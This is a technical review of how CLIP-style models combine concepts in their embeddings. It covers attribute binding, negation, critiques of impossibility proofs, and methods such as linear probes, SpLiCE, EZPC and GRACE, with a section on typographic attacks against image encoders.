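In a CLIP-style model, the text embedding of a combination lies near a sum of vectors for its parts. This sum can represent what a picture contains, but often not how the parts fit together. For "a red car and a blue dog", it may capture both objects and both colours but not which colour belongs to which object. A negated search, such as "a street without cars", has to exclude something.

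### Adding concepts together

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied phrases that combine concepts, such as a colour and an object. They approximated the embedding of each phrase by a sum:

t(green house) ≈ u₀ + u_green + u_house

Here u₀ is the average embedding of all the phrases on a list. The ideal word u_green is the average embedding of the phrases that contain "green", minus u₀, and u_house is calculated the same way. An ideal word differs from the embedding of the word alone, and it depends on the list. For example, if the list contains "green house", the special meaning of "greenhouse" affects u_green. When the approximation is good, 250 ideal words and u₀ can replace the 10,000 phrase embeddings for 50 colours and 200 objects.

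Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, extended this idea to scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contained it in a given position. On one set of synthetic scenes, the sum of the two objects' vectors accounted for 92% of the variation in CLIP's text embeddings and 84% in its image embeddings. In untrained encoders the figures were 69% and 53%, so part of the additive structure comes from the architecture.

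Object vectors can also be used to edit a scene's embedding. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube usually gave an embedding that matched the edited scene. On one dataset of rendered shapes, the nearest scene was almost always the intended one.

### Why a sum can lose the pairing

If the ideal-word approximation were exact, then

t(red car) + t(blue dog) = t(red dog) + t(blue car)

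because both sides contain the same ideal words. Taking the dot product with any image embedding v shows that the two phrases on the left have the same total score as the two on the right. In a picture of a red car and a blue dog, the two true phrases therefore can't both outscore the two false ones, however good the image encoder is. Similarly, if a caption's embedding is a sum of word vectors, swapping the colours leaves it unchanged.

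A sum can keep track of which colour belongs to which object if the model combines each colour with its object before adding. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) analyses a code that does this. Each colour and each object gets a random list of +1s and −1s. To represent "red car", the code multiplies the lists for "red" and "car" coordinate by coordinate. The products for "red car" and "red dog" are nearly perpendicular, so swapping the colours changes the sum. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a scene's embedding and that of its colour-swapped version was almost 0 with two objects, 0.5 with four and 0.75 with eight.

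The product for "red car" is also nearly perpendicular to the vector for "car", so a search for "car" would miss the picture. Lo solves this by adding the object's own vector to each product, which halves the gap between the correct and swapped scenes. One vector can record both the objects and the pairing, although this code is designed by hand, not learned by CLIP.

CLIP's embeddings do contain some information about pairing. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the objects in a scene, and the probes were right 96% of the time for images and essentially always for text. After the researchers subtracted the vectors for individual colours and shapes, accuracy was still 85% and 99%. The probes must therefore use something beyond a list of concepts. (A probe on an untrained image encoder reached 71%, so training is only partly responsible.)

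A probe works within one modality, but CLIP's score compares images with text, so matching new combinations requires both encoders to have compatible rules for turning "red" and "cube" into "red cube". Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP has a simple rule by training small networks to predict its embeddings from lists of colours and shapes. On combinations left out of training, the predicted image embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. A simple rule would have been easier to learn, though the networks could have missed one that they are bad at finding.

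The same researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when training covered 40% of the objects instead of 30%. Products of concept vectors described the successful models well. Because these models also compared single vectors by cosine, that design alone doesn't prevent pairing, though the scenes were far simpler than photographs.

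### How well do models detect swapped captions?

In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described models like CLIP as behaving like bags of words, meaning that they respond to the words in a caption but hardly to their order. Their ARO benchmark tests whether a model can choose the correct caption over one that swaps the attributes of two objects, or the two objects in a relation. Some captions in ARO's tests of word order were ungrammatical, so a model could reject them without using the image. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe, was designed to remove such shortcuts.

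The problem persists in newer models. Lo tested 14 models on SugarCrepe, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Each question has a correct caption and an altered one, so guessing would score 50%. The table also gives the average distance between the two captions' embeddings.

| Change to the caption | Distance between captions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two objects | 0.266 | 64.9% |
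| Swap two attributes | 0.305 | 68.4% |
| Replace a relation | 0.339 | 70.1% |
| Replace an attribute | 0.410 | 82.8% |
| Replace an object | 0.490 | 92.9% |

An image's scores for two captions can't differ by more than the distance between the captions' embeddings. For simple captions with two coloured objects, the text encoders of 18 models placed the correct and swapped versions 0.20 to 0.32 apart (cosines of about 0.95 to 0.98). This distance is large enough to allow a correct decision, since CLIP often chooses labels by margins below 0.01, but the image embedding also has to differ in the matching direction.

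The text encoder represents relations between objects especially poorly. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) trained classifiers on captions and tested them on edited captions. Classifiers using CLIP's encoding identified colours better than those using word counts when the old colour word no longer appeared in the edited caption. On a measure of how well the classifiers followed edits to spatial relations, CLIP's encoding scored 0.040 and word counts scored 0.173.

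Contrastive training offers little reward for learning which attribute belongs to which object. A batch rarely contains both "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog", so a model can usually pick the right caption from its words alone. Lo proves a limit on this reward for a simplified loss with one mismatched caption per image. If one mismatched caption in a million has the same words paired differently, learning the pairing lowers the loss by less than 0.000001, apart from a small term that shrinks as other captions become easier to reject.

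Adding swapped captions to training helps but doesn't solve the problem. Lo reports that in an experiment on COCO, accuracy on swaps rose from 62% with no deliberately swapped captions to 70% when every mismatched caption was a swap. The remaining errors suggest that the encoders also have trouble learning a shared rule.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) suggests another cause: single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to several features, such as both squares and circles. Features that shared more neurons had embeddings that were harder to tell apart, but the correlation was weak. The experiment also measured confusion between individual features, not between pairings, so it offers little evidence about binding.

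### Is an ideal CLIP impossible?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry itself. They ask whether perfect encoders could place images and texts on the sphere so that cosine similarity met four conditions:

| Condition | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Content | A picture of a dog and a cat scores higher with "dog" than with "car" |
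| Attribute binding | Swapping the colours of two objects changes the image embedding |
| Spatial relations | Moving a cup from the left of a plate to the right changes the image embedding |
| Negation | "Not a dog" is closer to "not a cat" than "dog" is to "cat" |

They conclude that a space meeting the content condition can't meet any of the others. Their proof first finds a place for an image of two objects. Write i₁, i₂, …, i_M for the embeddings of single objects. The proof chooses the unit vector z that maximises

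z·i₁ + z·i₂ − (z·i₃ + … + z·i_M)

If the embeddings of all the objects sum to zero, the best z is the normalised sum of i₁ and i₂. Kang and colleagues then assume that adding a colour moves every object's embedding in the same direction, towards the text embedding for that colour. A red car with a blue dog and a blue car with a red dog therefore have the same sum, which violates the binding condition.

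But the content condition doesn't require z to maximise anything. It requires only that the objects in the picture score higher than absent ones, and many points near the normalised sum satisfy that. Suppose that "car", "dog" and a third direction p are perpendicular, and leave out the colour components, which are the same in both pictures. Place the two pictures at

0.7 car + 0.7 dog + 0.14p and 0.7 car + 0.7 dog − 0.14p

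Each picture has a cosine of about 0.7 with "car" and with "dog", and 0 with any absent object whose direction is perpendicular to all three directions. The two pictures have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, so the model can distinguish them. If each caption has the same embedding as its picture, the correct caption's cosine with the picture is about 0.04 higher than the swapped caption's. At CLIP's scale of 100, that difference gives odds of about 50 to 1 in favor of the correct caption.

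The exact superposition therefore comes from the maximisation step, because the inequalities alone don't force it. The assumption that random embeddings sum to roughly zero is also doubtful, because 500 independent random unit vectors typically sum to a vector of length about 22. Lo proves a more general result, which requires that present objects outrank absent ones and that the correct caption outranks every caption for a different scene. In 512 dimensions, some arrangement of embeddings meets both requirements for scenes of up to 256 objects. The proof doesn't show that training will find such an arrangement.

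The argument about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues choose the embedding of "not a dog" to maximise its total score with pictures of other objects minus its score with dog pictures. This gives the exact opposite of the dog picture's embedding. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are then as far apart as "dog" and "cat", which breaks the condition. Other choices avoid this. Let m be a direction perpendicular to all the object vectors, and set

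t(not a dog) = 0.8m − 0.6 dog

with a dog photograph at 0.98 dog + 0.2m, and the equivalent points for cats. If "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0, "not a dog" has a cosine of −0.6 with "dog" and 0.64 with "not a cat". It scores −0.43 with the dog photograph and 0.16 with the cat photograph, as the condition requires.

For spatial relations, the proof again chooses embeddings that maximise sums of scores. It considers a picture that shares an object's location with a second picture and a spatial relation with a third. Under the condition, the part of the first picture's embedding that represents layout must have a positive dot product with the corresponding part of each of the other two. A vector halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a positive dot product with both.

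*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) gave an earlier impossibility proof under the much stricter requirement that true descriptions have a cosine of exactly 1 with an image and false ones exactly −1. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a cat photograph and a dog photograph, so the embeddings of all three would have to lie at the same point. Brody left open whether a looser requirement could work.

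Approximate superposition is still a useful description of how CLIP behaves. In a normalised sum of k perpendicular object vectors, each vector has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with the sum, so each object becomes harder to detect as more are added. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline in COCO photographs. Images with more than about six to eight labelled objects were no closer to their labels than images of random noise were.

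### Comparing patches with words

Kang and colleagues propose replacing the single cosine with a dense cosine similarity map, a table of the cosines between the encoders' vectors for every image patch and every piece of text. A small convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 examples, turns the map into one score. For words such as "above" and "not", which don't name anything visible, the method replaces the word's measured row of cosines with a fixed random pattern that the network learns to recognise.

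The table compares ordinary CLIP with a map that uses the same encoders and a network trained on COCO.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Similarity map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of rendered shapes | 25% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Attributes in ARO | 50% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations in WhatsUp | 25% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Negation with COCO images | 25% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

The large gain on spatial relations makes sense because the map records where each patch is. A version trained on synthetic pictures reached 62.6% on WhatsUp, but only 48.6% without the fixed patterns. A small network trained on CLIP's final image and text embeddings scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. This favours the map, but the final embeddings may still contain the spatial information, since a different classifier or more training data might recover it.

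The map also reduced accuracy from 67.7% to 43.7% on a dataset of flowers, but only from 82.6% to 79.2% on a set of common objects. A search system would have to store many vectors per image and run the network for every image-text pair. A concept would no longer correspond to a region of one sphere, because the score depends on a pattern of many similarities.

### What happens to "not"

NegBench, which Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests negation with image searches such as "a dog but not on grass". It also has multiple-choice questions in which a model chooses among four captions, some of which state that an object is absent. *SpaceVLM* reports that CLIP got 39.2% of the multiple-choice questions right on COCO images, but only 6.6% when the correct caption was purely negative. SigLIP 2 got 9.2% of those questions right. Random guessing would score 25%, so both models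 are biased toward the other captions.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase moved the text embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction (the average cosine between the changes for different concepts was 0.62). However, a change of this size leaves "not a dog" with a cosine of about 0.95 to "a dog", so both phrases match many of the same pictures.

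Adding the same vector n to every text embedding to represent "not" wouldn't be enough to exclude a concept. An image v would score v·t_dog + v·n with "not a dog", and the first term would still raise the scores of dog photographs. To exclude dogs, the dog component itself has to shrink or change sign. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a linear classifier to find a negation direction and moves representations along it inside the text encoder. Later layers might turn this shift into a change that depends on the concept, which adding a fixed vector to the final embedding can't do.

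Contrastive training also gives a poor signal for negation. As Kang and colleagues point out, a caption such as "an image without a turtle" is true of nearly every other image in a batch, so it produces many false negatives. The caption's PMI with an image also depends on when people mention that something is missing. People might write "no dog" under a picture of an empty kennel, but hardly ever under a picture of a car.

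### Near A and outside N

*SpaceVLM* handles negation without changing the encoders. A language model splits a query into what should be present, A, and what should be absent, N. For "a dog but not on grass", these might be "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of grass". The target region contains the points whose cosine similarity is at least t with the text embedding of A and less than t with that of N. This is the part of a spherical cap around A's embedding that lies outside an equally large cap around N's.

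The method then reduces the region to one direction. Let θ be the angle between A and N, and let α = arccos t be the angular radius of each cap. Consider the circle through A and N, and measure angles from N towards A. The cap around N ends at α, and the cap around A ends at θ + α. If the caps overlap, the target region runs between these two angles, so its midpoint is at α + θ/2. The unit vector at that angle is

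d = [sin(α + θ/2) A − sin(α − θ/2) N] / sin θ

The algorithm in *SpaceVLM* has this minus sign, although the paper's displayed equation has a plus, which would move d towards the unwanted concept.

For A and N with a cosine of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.92, θ is 36.9 degrees and α is 23.1 degrees. This gives

d = 1.105A − 0.135N

which is only 4.6 degrees from A, on the side away from N. The score for an image is therefore 1.105 times its similarity to A minus 0.135 times its similarity to N. An extra 0.08 in similarity to "grass" costs a picture as much as losing about 0.01 in similarity to "dog". A picture that matches "dog" especially well can still rank first with the dog on grass, because the method penalises N without strictly excluding it.

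*SpaceVLM* recommends thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95. Caps this small around text embeddings almost certainly contain no images, since even matching images and captions in CLIP typically have a cosine of only about 0.3. The caps cover a region of text embeddings, and the threshold mainly controls how much of N to subtract. In the example above, the weight on N is −0.215 at a threshold of 0.90 and close to zero at 0.95.

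The formula also assumes that the two caps overlap, which requires the cosine between A and N to exceed 2t² − 1. At t = 0.92 this limit is 0.69. For less similar texts, the cap around A lies outside the cap around N, so the midpoint should be A itself. But the formula still gives N a positive weight, which moves d towards N.

Despite these problems, the method improves results considerably. In searches of COCO, the share of negated queries for which CLIP ranked a correct image first rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, about the same as the 29.8% for queries without negation. For SigLIP 2 it rose from 32.0% to 43.3%, compared with 43.4% without negation. The multiple-choice results on COCO improved even more:

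| Correct caption | CLIP | CLIP with SpaceVLM | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 with SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only says what is present | 70.0% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 75.1% |
| Only says what is absent | 6.6% | 71.8% | 9.2% | 70.3% |
| Says both | 38.4% | 50.0% | 32.8% | 45.7% |
| Average | 39.2% | 66.3% | 29.8% | 63.6% |

The search results are weaker evidence for the geometry than the multiple-choice results. Since d is so close to A, deleting the negated phrase might achieve much of the same gain in search, and searching with A alone would test this. In the multiple-choice task, a purely negative caption names only the absent object, so deleting the negated phrase would leave nothing specific to compare. The method also isn't entirely free of training, because the language model that split the queries had been fine-tuned on small parts of COCO and another dataset in the benchmark, and the threshold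 was tuned for each dataset.

### Can one vector mean "not a cat"?

*SpaceVLM* claims that no single vector can express negation, meaning that no vector n gives every cat picture a score of at most β and every other picture a score of at least β + δ, for any positive gap δ. This claim is false if, as the method assumes, concepts are cleanly separable, so that one cosine threshold can decide whether an embedding belongs to a concept.

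Suppose every cat picture has a cosine of at least c with a vector w, and every other picture has a cosine of at most c − δ. If n = −w, then cat pictures have a cosine of at most −c with n, and all others have at least −c + δ. This is the separation that the claim rules out. The region outside a cap around w is itself a cap, centred on n.

The proof in *SpaceVLM* doesn't cover this case because it doesn't account for negative thresholds. It uses many unrelated non-cat pictures whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular and shows that they can't all have a clearly positive score with the same vector. This forces β + δ to be zero or less, but β can be negative, so there is no contradiction. CLIP's image embeddings also aren't nearly perpendicular, because they lie in a narrow cone.

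There is limited evidence that a cap can cleanly separate a concept's images from others. *SpaceVLM* cites high similarities within CIFAR-100 classes, but clean separation also requires lower similarities between different classes, and the capsule measurements showed a lot of overlap. If no cap separates cats from other pictures, the reversed vector will fail on the same pictures as the original threshold.

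A reversed vector also doesn't work as an ordinary caption. A photograph of a sofa might have a cosine of 0.28 with "a sofa", 0.18 with "a dog" and 0.15 with "a cat". Its cosine with the reversed cat vector would then be −0.15, so the true caption "not a cat" would rank below the false caption "a dog". Adding a component that all images share, like m in the earlier example, can raise the score of "not a cat" for every picture. *SpaceVLM* does something similar for searches that only exclude a concept, using "This is a photo" as A.

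## How are concepts read out with words and labelled examples?

A researcher can use labelled pictures or a concept's name to test whether CLIP's embeddings record that concept, such as wearing glasses. Either one gives a concept direction, and the concept's region is the set of points with a large component along that direction. With both approaches, researchers find only the concepts they thought to look for. A concept that an embedding records may have no effect on the labels the model assigns.

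### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on embeddings while the encoder stays fixed. The researcher embeds some pictures that show the concept and some that don't, then fits a vector w and a number b so that

p(v) = σ(w·v + b)

is close to 1 for pictures with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The function σ is the sigmoid from SigLIP's loss. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, minimises the average of −log p(v) for the positive examples and −log(1 − p(v)) for the negative ones. The probe predicts the concept wherever w·v + b > 0. This is a half-space, and it cuts a spherical cap centred on w out of the unit sphere.

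The cap depends on whatever separates the two sets of pictures, so if most of the dog pictures show grass and most of the others were taken indoors, the probe may detect grass. Even with well-chosen examples, w may differ from the direction in which the concept moves an embedding. Suppose, in a toy space of two dimensions, that a dog adds (1, 0) to an embedding and grass adds (1, 1). The second coordinate measures grass, so a probe for dogs has to subtract it from the first, which gives w = (1, −1). This probe detects dogs perfectly, but w is poorly suited to editing because adding it to an embedding adds two units of dog and removes one unit of grass.

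A concept activation vector is the direction of such a probe, often fitted to the vectors in a layer inside a network. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, credit Been Kim and colleagues with popularising the method in 2018. It measures how quickly the network's output changes as a layer's vector moves along the concept direction. For CLIP's final embedding, if we ignore the rescaling to length 1, moving v by a small amount εw changes the lead of "dog" over "cat" by

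ε w·(t_dog − t_cat)

If w is perpendicular to t_dog − t_cat, the change is zero, no matter how accurately the probe detects its concept. A choice among a few labels depends on only a few directions, so it doesn't use most of what a probe could find in 512 coordinates. That information might matter for a different list of labels.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) points out that sensitivity can't establish whether a concept was necessary or sufficient for a prediction. That requires removing concepts and checking whether the prediction changes.

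### Words in place of labelled pictures

In a CLIP-style model, the text embedding of a concept's name can replace w, so no one has to label any pictures. Moayeri and colleagues extended this idea, which they call text-to-concept, to image encoders trained without text. They passed ImageNet pictures through CLIP and another encoder, then learned a matrix W and a vector b that minimised the average of

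‖W f(x) + b − v(x)‖²

where f(x) is the other encoder's output for picture x and v(x) is CLIP's. After this conversion, they could compare the other encoder's output directly with CLIP's text embeddings. With a network that had learned from pictures alone, the phrase "in a tree" ranked highest the classes of animals that often appear in trees.

On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes and labelled attributes, the method scored a picture with an attribute higher than one without it in about 80% of comparisons. In some tests, particularly on colours, the converted encoders classified pictures better than the CLIP model whose text encoder they used. The directions given by words therefore correspond to information that other vision models also learn.

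But scoring each word separately leaves a lot of duplication. A dog picture may score highly with "dog", "puppy", "pet" and "leash", and the separate scores don't measure how much each word adds to the others.

### SpLiCE: an image as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead fitted all the words together, writing each image embedding as a sum of a few vocabulary terms with positive weights. Their vocabulary was the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions, after they removed near-duplicates.

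The modality gap gets in the way. Word embeddings lie in the text cone, and a sum of them with positive weights stays in that cone, so it can't come close to an image. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word, and rescales the results to length 1. If z is the centred image and c_j is the centred embedding of word j, SpLiCE chooses weights a_j ≥ 0 that minimise

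‖Σ_j a_j c_j − z‖² + 2λ Σ_j a_j

The first term rewards a close match, and the second sets most of the weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer words with nonzero weights. Adding the average image embedding back and rescaling gives a reconstruction that can replace the original embedding in CLIP.

Suppose a centred photograph has cosines of 0.6 with "dog", 0.4 with "grass" and 0.1 with "car", and that the three words are perpendicular. The best weight for each word is then its cosine minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the photograph becomes 0.4 dog + 0.2 grass. This reconstruction has a cosine of only 0.72 with the centred photograph, because most of the remainder is perpendicular to all three words.

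Bhalla and colleagues required positive weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They also found that the embeddings of antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Allowing negative weights made the reconstructions slightly closer to the original embeddings, but the chosen words matched human captions less well.

With 5 to 20 words per image, SpLiCE gave some informative descriptions. It represented ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It gave a high weight to "lilac flowers" for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the butterfly pictures that Bhalla and colleagues checked contained purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". This led them to find that at least 70 of the class's 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear.

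They also tested an intervention on photographs of celebrities' faces. They set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and measured how well classifiers could still recognise gender and glasses.

| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embeddings | 98% | 91% |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 97% | 88% |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE without the glasses words | 96% | 69% |
| Linear probe on SpLiCE | 89% | 88% |
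| Linear probe on SpLiCE without the glasses words | 85% | 59% |

Removing the words mostly affected the intended concept, which is good evidence that their weights carried information about glasses. However, the test edits SpLiCE's reconstruction, not how CLIP produced the embedding.

The reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings than those built from random vectors, yet they preserved much more zero-shot accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP also records details, such as visual noise, that words don't capture. The words probably also preserve more accuracy because classification needs only the few directions that separate the labels, which common words cover better than random vectors do. Accuracy still fell considerably. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CLIP model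 classified 61.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly with its own embeddings and 42.9% with SpLiCE's.

### EZPC: splitting a label's score into concepts

SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for every picture. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, replaced this with a projection that they learn once. Their method, EZPC, has a direction a_j for each of several thousand phrases, such as "large wings", that a language model wrote. The score of label k for an image v is

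Σ_j (v·a_j)(t_k·a_j)

Concept j contributes a lot when both the image and the label have large components along a_j. One part of the training loss keeps each a_j close to the text embedding of its phrase, and another makes the label probabilities match CLIP's.

EZPC keeps most of CLIP's accuracy. In the table, accuracy is the harmonic mean of the results for training classes and held-out classes. Agreement is the share of pictures to which EZPC and CLIP assign the same label.

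| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE | Agreement of EZPC with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.0% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 38.9% | 92.9% |
| Bird species | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 79.9% |

For an explanation of CLIP, agreement with CLIP's labels matters more than accuracy. On CIFAR-100, EZPC is almost as accurate as CLIP but gives a different label for one picture in five.

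Neither number shows that the directions represent the concepts their phrases describe. If A is the matrix with the directions a_j as columns, the score equals v·(AAᵀt_k). When AAᵀ is the identity matrix, this equals CLIP's score whatever the columns represent, so using the embedding's raw coordinates as directions would give perfect agreement. Ozdemir and colleagues found that training only for agreement gave the highest accuracy, but that emphasising agreement too strongly brought unrelated concepts into the explanations.

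They report that the learned directions have an average cosine of 0.65 with the text embeddings of their own phrases, and take this as a sign that the directions kept the phrases' meanings. However, the text embeddings of two different phrases have an average cosine of 0.69 in the same model, so 0.65 is weak evidence. The pictures that score highest on a direction are stronger evidence, since they show birds for "large wings" and architecture for "large buildings".

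To test whether the concepts matter to a prediction, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten that contributed most to a label's score. This changed the predicted label for 16.9% of pictures, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. They conclude that CLIP uses these directions causally, but the test subtracts terms from EZPC's own sum, where removing the largest terms is bound to have a larger effect than removing random ones. For about 83% of pictures, the label stayed the same without the ten concepts that a user would see as the explanation. Pictures have 490 active concepts on average, so the remaining ones are usually enough to produce the same label.

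### Preserving similarities between images

Peirone and colleagues' method, GRACE, learns a decomposition that is meant to work across datasets. It first computes the cosine between an image and every word in a vocabulary. A small network then uses the whole image embedding to lower the scores of irrelevant words, and a softmax turns the results into weights. GRACE sums the word embeddings using these weights and applies a learned rotation, which can move the sum towards the image embeddings without changing the angles between word embeddings.

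GRACE's training loss requires each reconstructed embedding to be closer to its original than to the embeddings of other images, but not to match it exactly. It also requires the similarities between reconstructions to match those between the originals. Other terms in the loss favour using few words, and using similar words for images of the same category.

After training on ImageNet, GRACE classified 48.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly and matched CLIP's prediction for 60.2%. SpLiCE classified 42.9% correctly and matched CLIP for 51.3%. GRACE lost more accuracy on datasets it hadn't trained on, with accuracy falling from 63.4% to 32.1% on flowers and from 80.9% to 62.7% on food. These results come from a different CLIP model and different tests than EZPC's, so they don't show which method is better.

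The weights may be more useful than the reconstructions. When people judged how similar two videos were, similarity based on GRACE's weights had a rank correlation of 0.56 with their judgements, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.52 for a score from the unmodified model.

Peirone and colleagues also removed one of the matched concepts from the weights for a pair of videos. The videos' similarity hardly changed under GRACE but fell under SpLiCE. They present GRACE's stability as robustness to mistakes, but it also means that no single word explains much of the similarity. This was one example, and like the EZPC test, it changed the decomposition, not the encoder.

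### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, so it gives a concept direction without any fitting. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in one of the original CLIP models. They looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, and adjusted artificial pictures to activate it as much as possible. OpenAI's summary of this research, *multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others respond to famous people, emotions or regions of the world.

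Not every concept had its own neuron. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that the information about it lay in a direction across many neurons or in a more complicated form.

When a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, text in an image can also make the model misclassify the image. One neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten words could also cause misclassification. Researchers call this use of text a typographic attack.

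Written words in an image still mislead later models, though less easily. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Word covered up | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
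| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Across 99 models, the written word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Accuracy with the word visible depended heavily on training data, with versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different datasets scoring between 68% and 92%.

An encoder can retain information about an object even when the picture is labelled wrongly. An OpenAI CLIP encoder scored only 33.9% in this test, but a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, a family of language models that accept pictures, scored 84.9% using the same encoder. The object must therefore still be recoverable from the encoder's output. However, LLaVA takes in vectors for many patches of the picture, so this result doesn't show how much information about the object remains in the single final embedding.

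In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested where in the encoder written words can be read out. They pasted the name of a wrong class onto ImageNet pictures and trained linear probes at every layer of five OpenCLIP models, some to identify the object and others the word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the layers, while word accuracy stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% in the final layer.

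The probes alone couldn't show that the models used this information. Hufe and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that attended strongly to text. Attention heads are the components that move information between parts of the picture. They stopped at most about 10% of the heads from contributing to the summary vector that becomes the embedding. Zero-shot accuracy on the altered pictures rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point.

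They also changed how strongly these heads attended to the picture. The model became more likely to name the object when they reduced this attention, and the written word when they increased it. This is much stronger evidence than removing terms from a fitted sum, because the intervention changes the computation that produces the embedding. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports a similar intervention in a language model that receives pictures, where changing certain neurons removed concepts from its captions.

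### The vocabulary and its synonyms

A method that describes images in words can't report a concept its vocabulary lacks, and usually reports the nearest available words instead. GRACE gave "casio g", part of the name of a watch, a high weight for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to its vocabulary, because its one- and two-word terms had no equivalent for names like "red-breasted merganser".

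Using more words can improve agreement with the original model. EZPC agreed with CLIP on 69% of ImageNet-100 images with 250 concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 93% with 4,751. But 250 directions span at most 250 of that model's 1,024 dimensions, so adding any directions, whatever their meaning, would produce some of this improvement. Learned dictionaries avoid a fixed vocabulary, but someone has to work out what each direction means.

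A larger vocabulary also contains more synonyms, and these compete for weight. Take the photograph with a cosine of 0.6 with "dog" and λ = 0.2, and suppose the vocabulary also contains "puppy", whose centred embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "dog". Solving SpLiCE's objective for these two words gives:

| Photograph's cosine with "puppy" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "puppy" |
|---|---|---|
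| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.45 |

A small change in the embedding replaces one word with another, even though the picture shows much the same thing. A weight of zero for "dog" therefore doesn't mean that the picture has no dog.

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) encountered this problem in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* when they applied SpLiCE to text prompts before and after tuning them for a particular dataset. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten. For a class of satellite images showing farmland, "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by "defend" and "baseman", even though classification had improved. They acknowledge that related words can replace one another, so some of the change may come from the decomposition. They also needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98 with the original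 prompt, far too many for a readable explanation.

Removing one word at a time can also be misleading when words have synonyms, because "puppy" may preserve a prediction after "dog" is removed. Canizales and colleagues instead look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts are removed. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction, which suggests that the classifier relied on the background.

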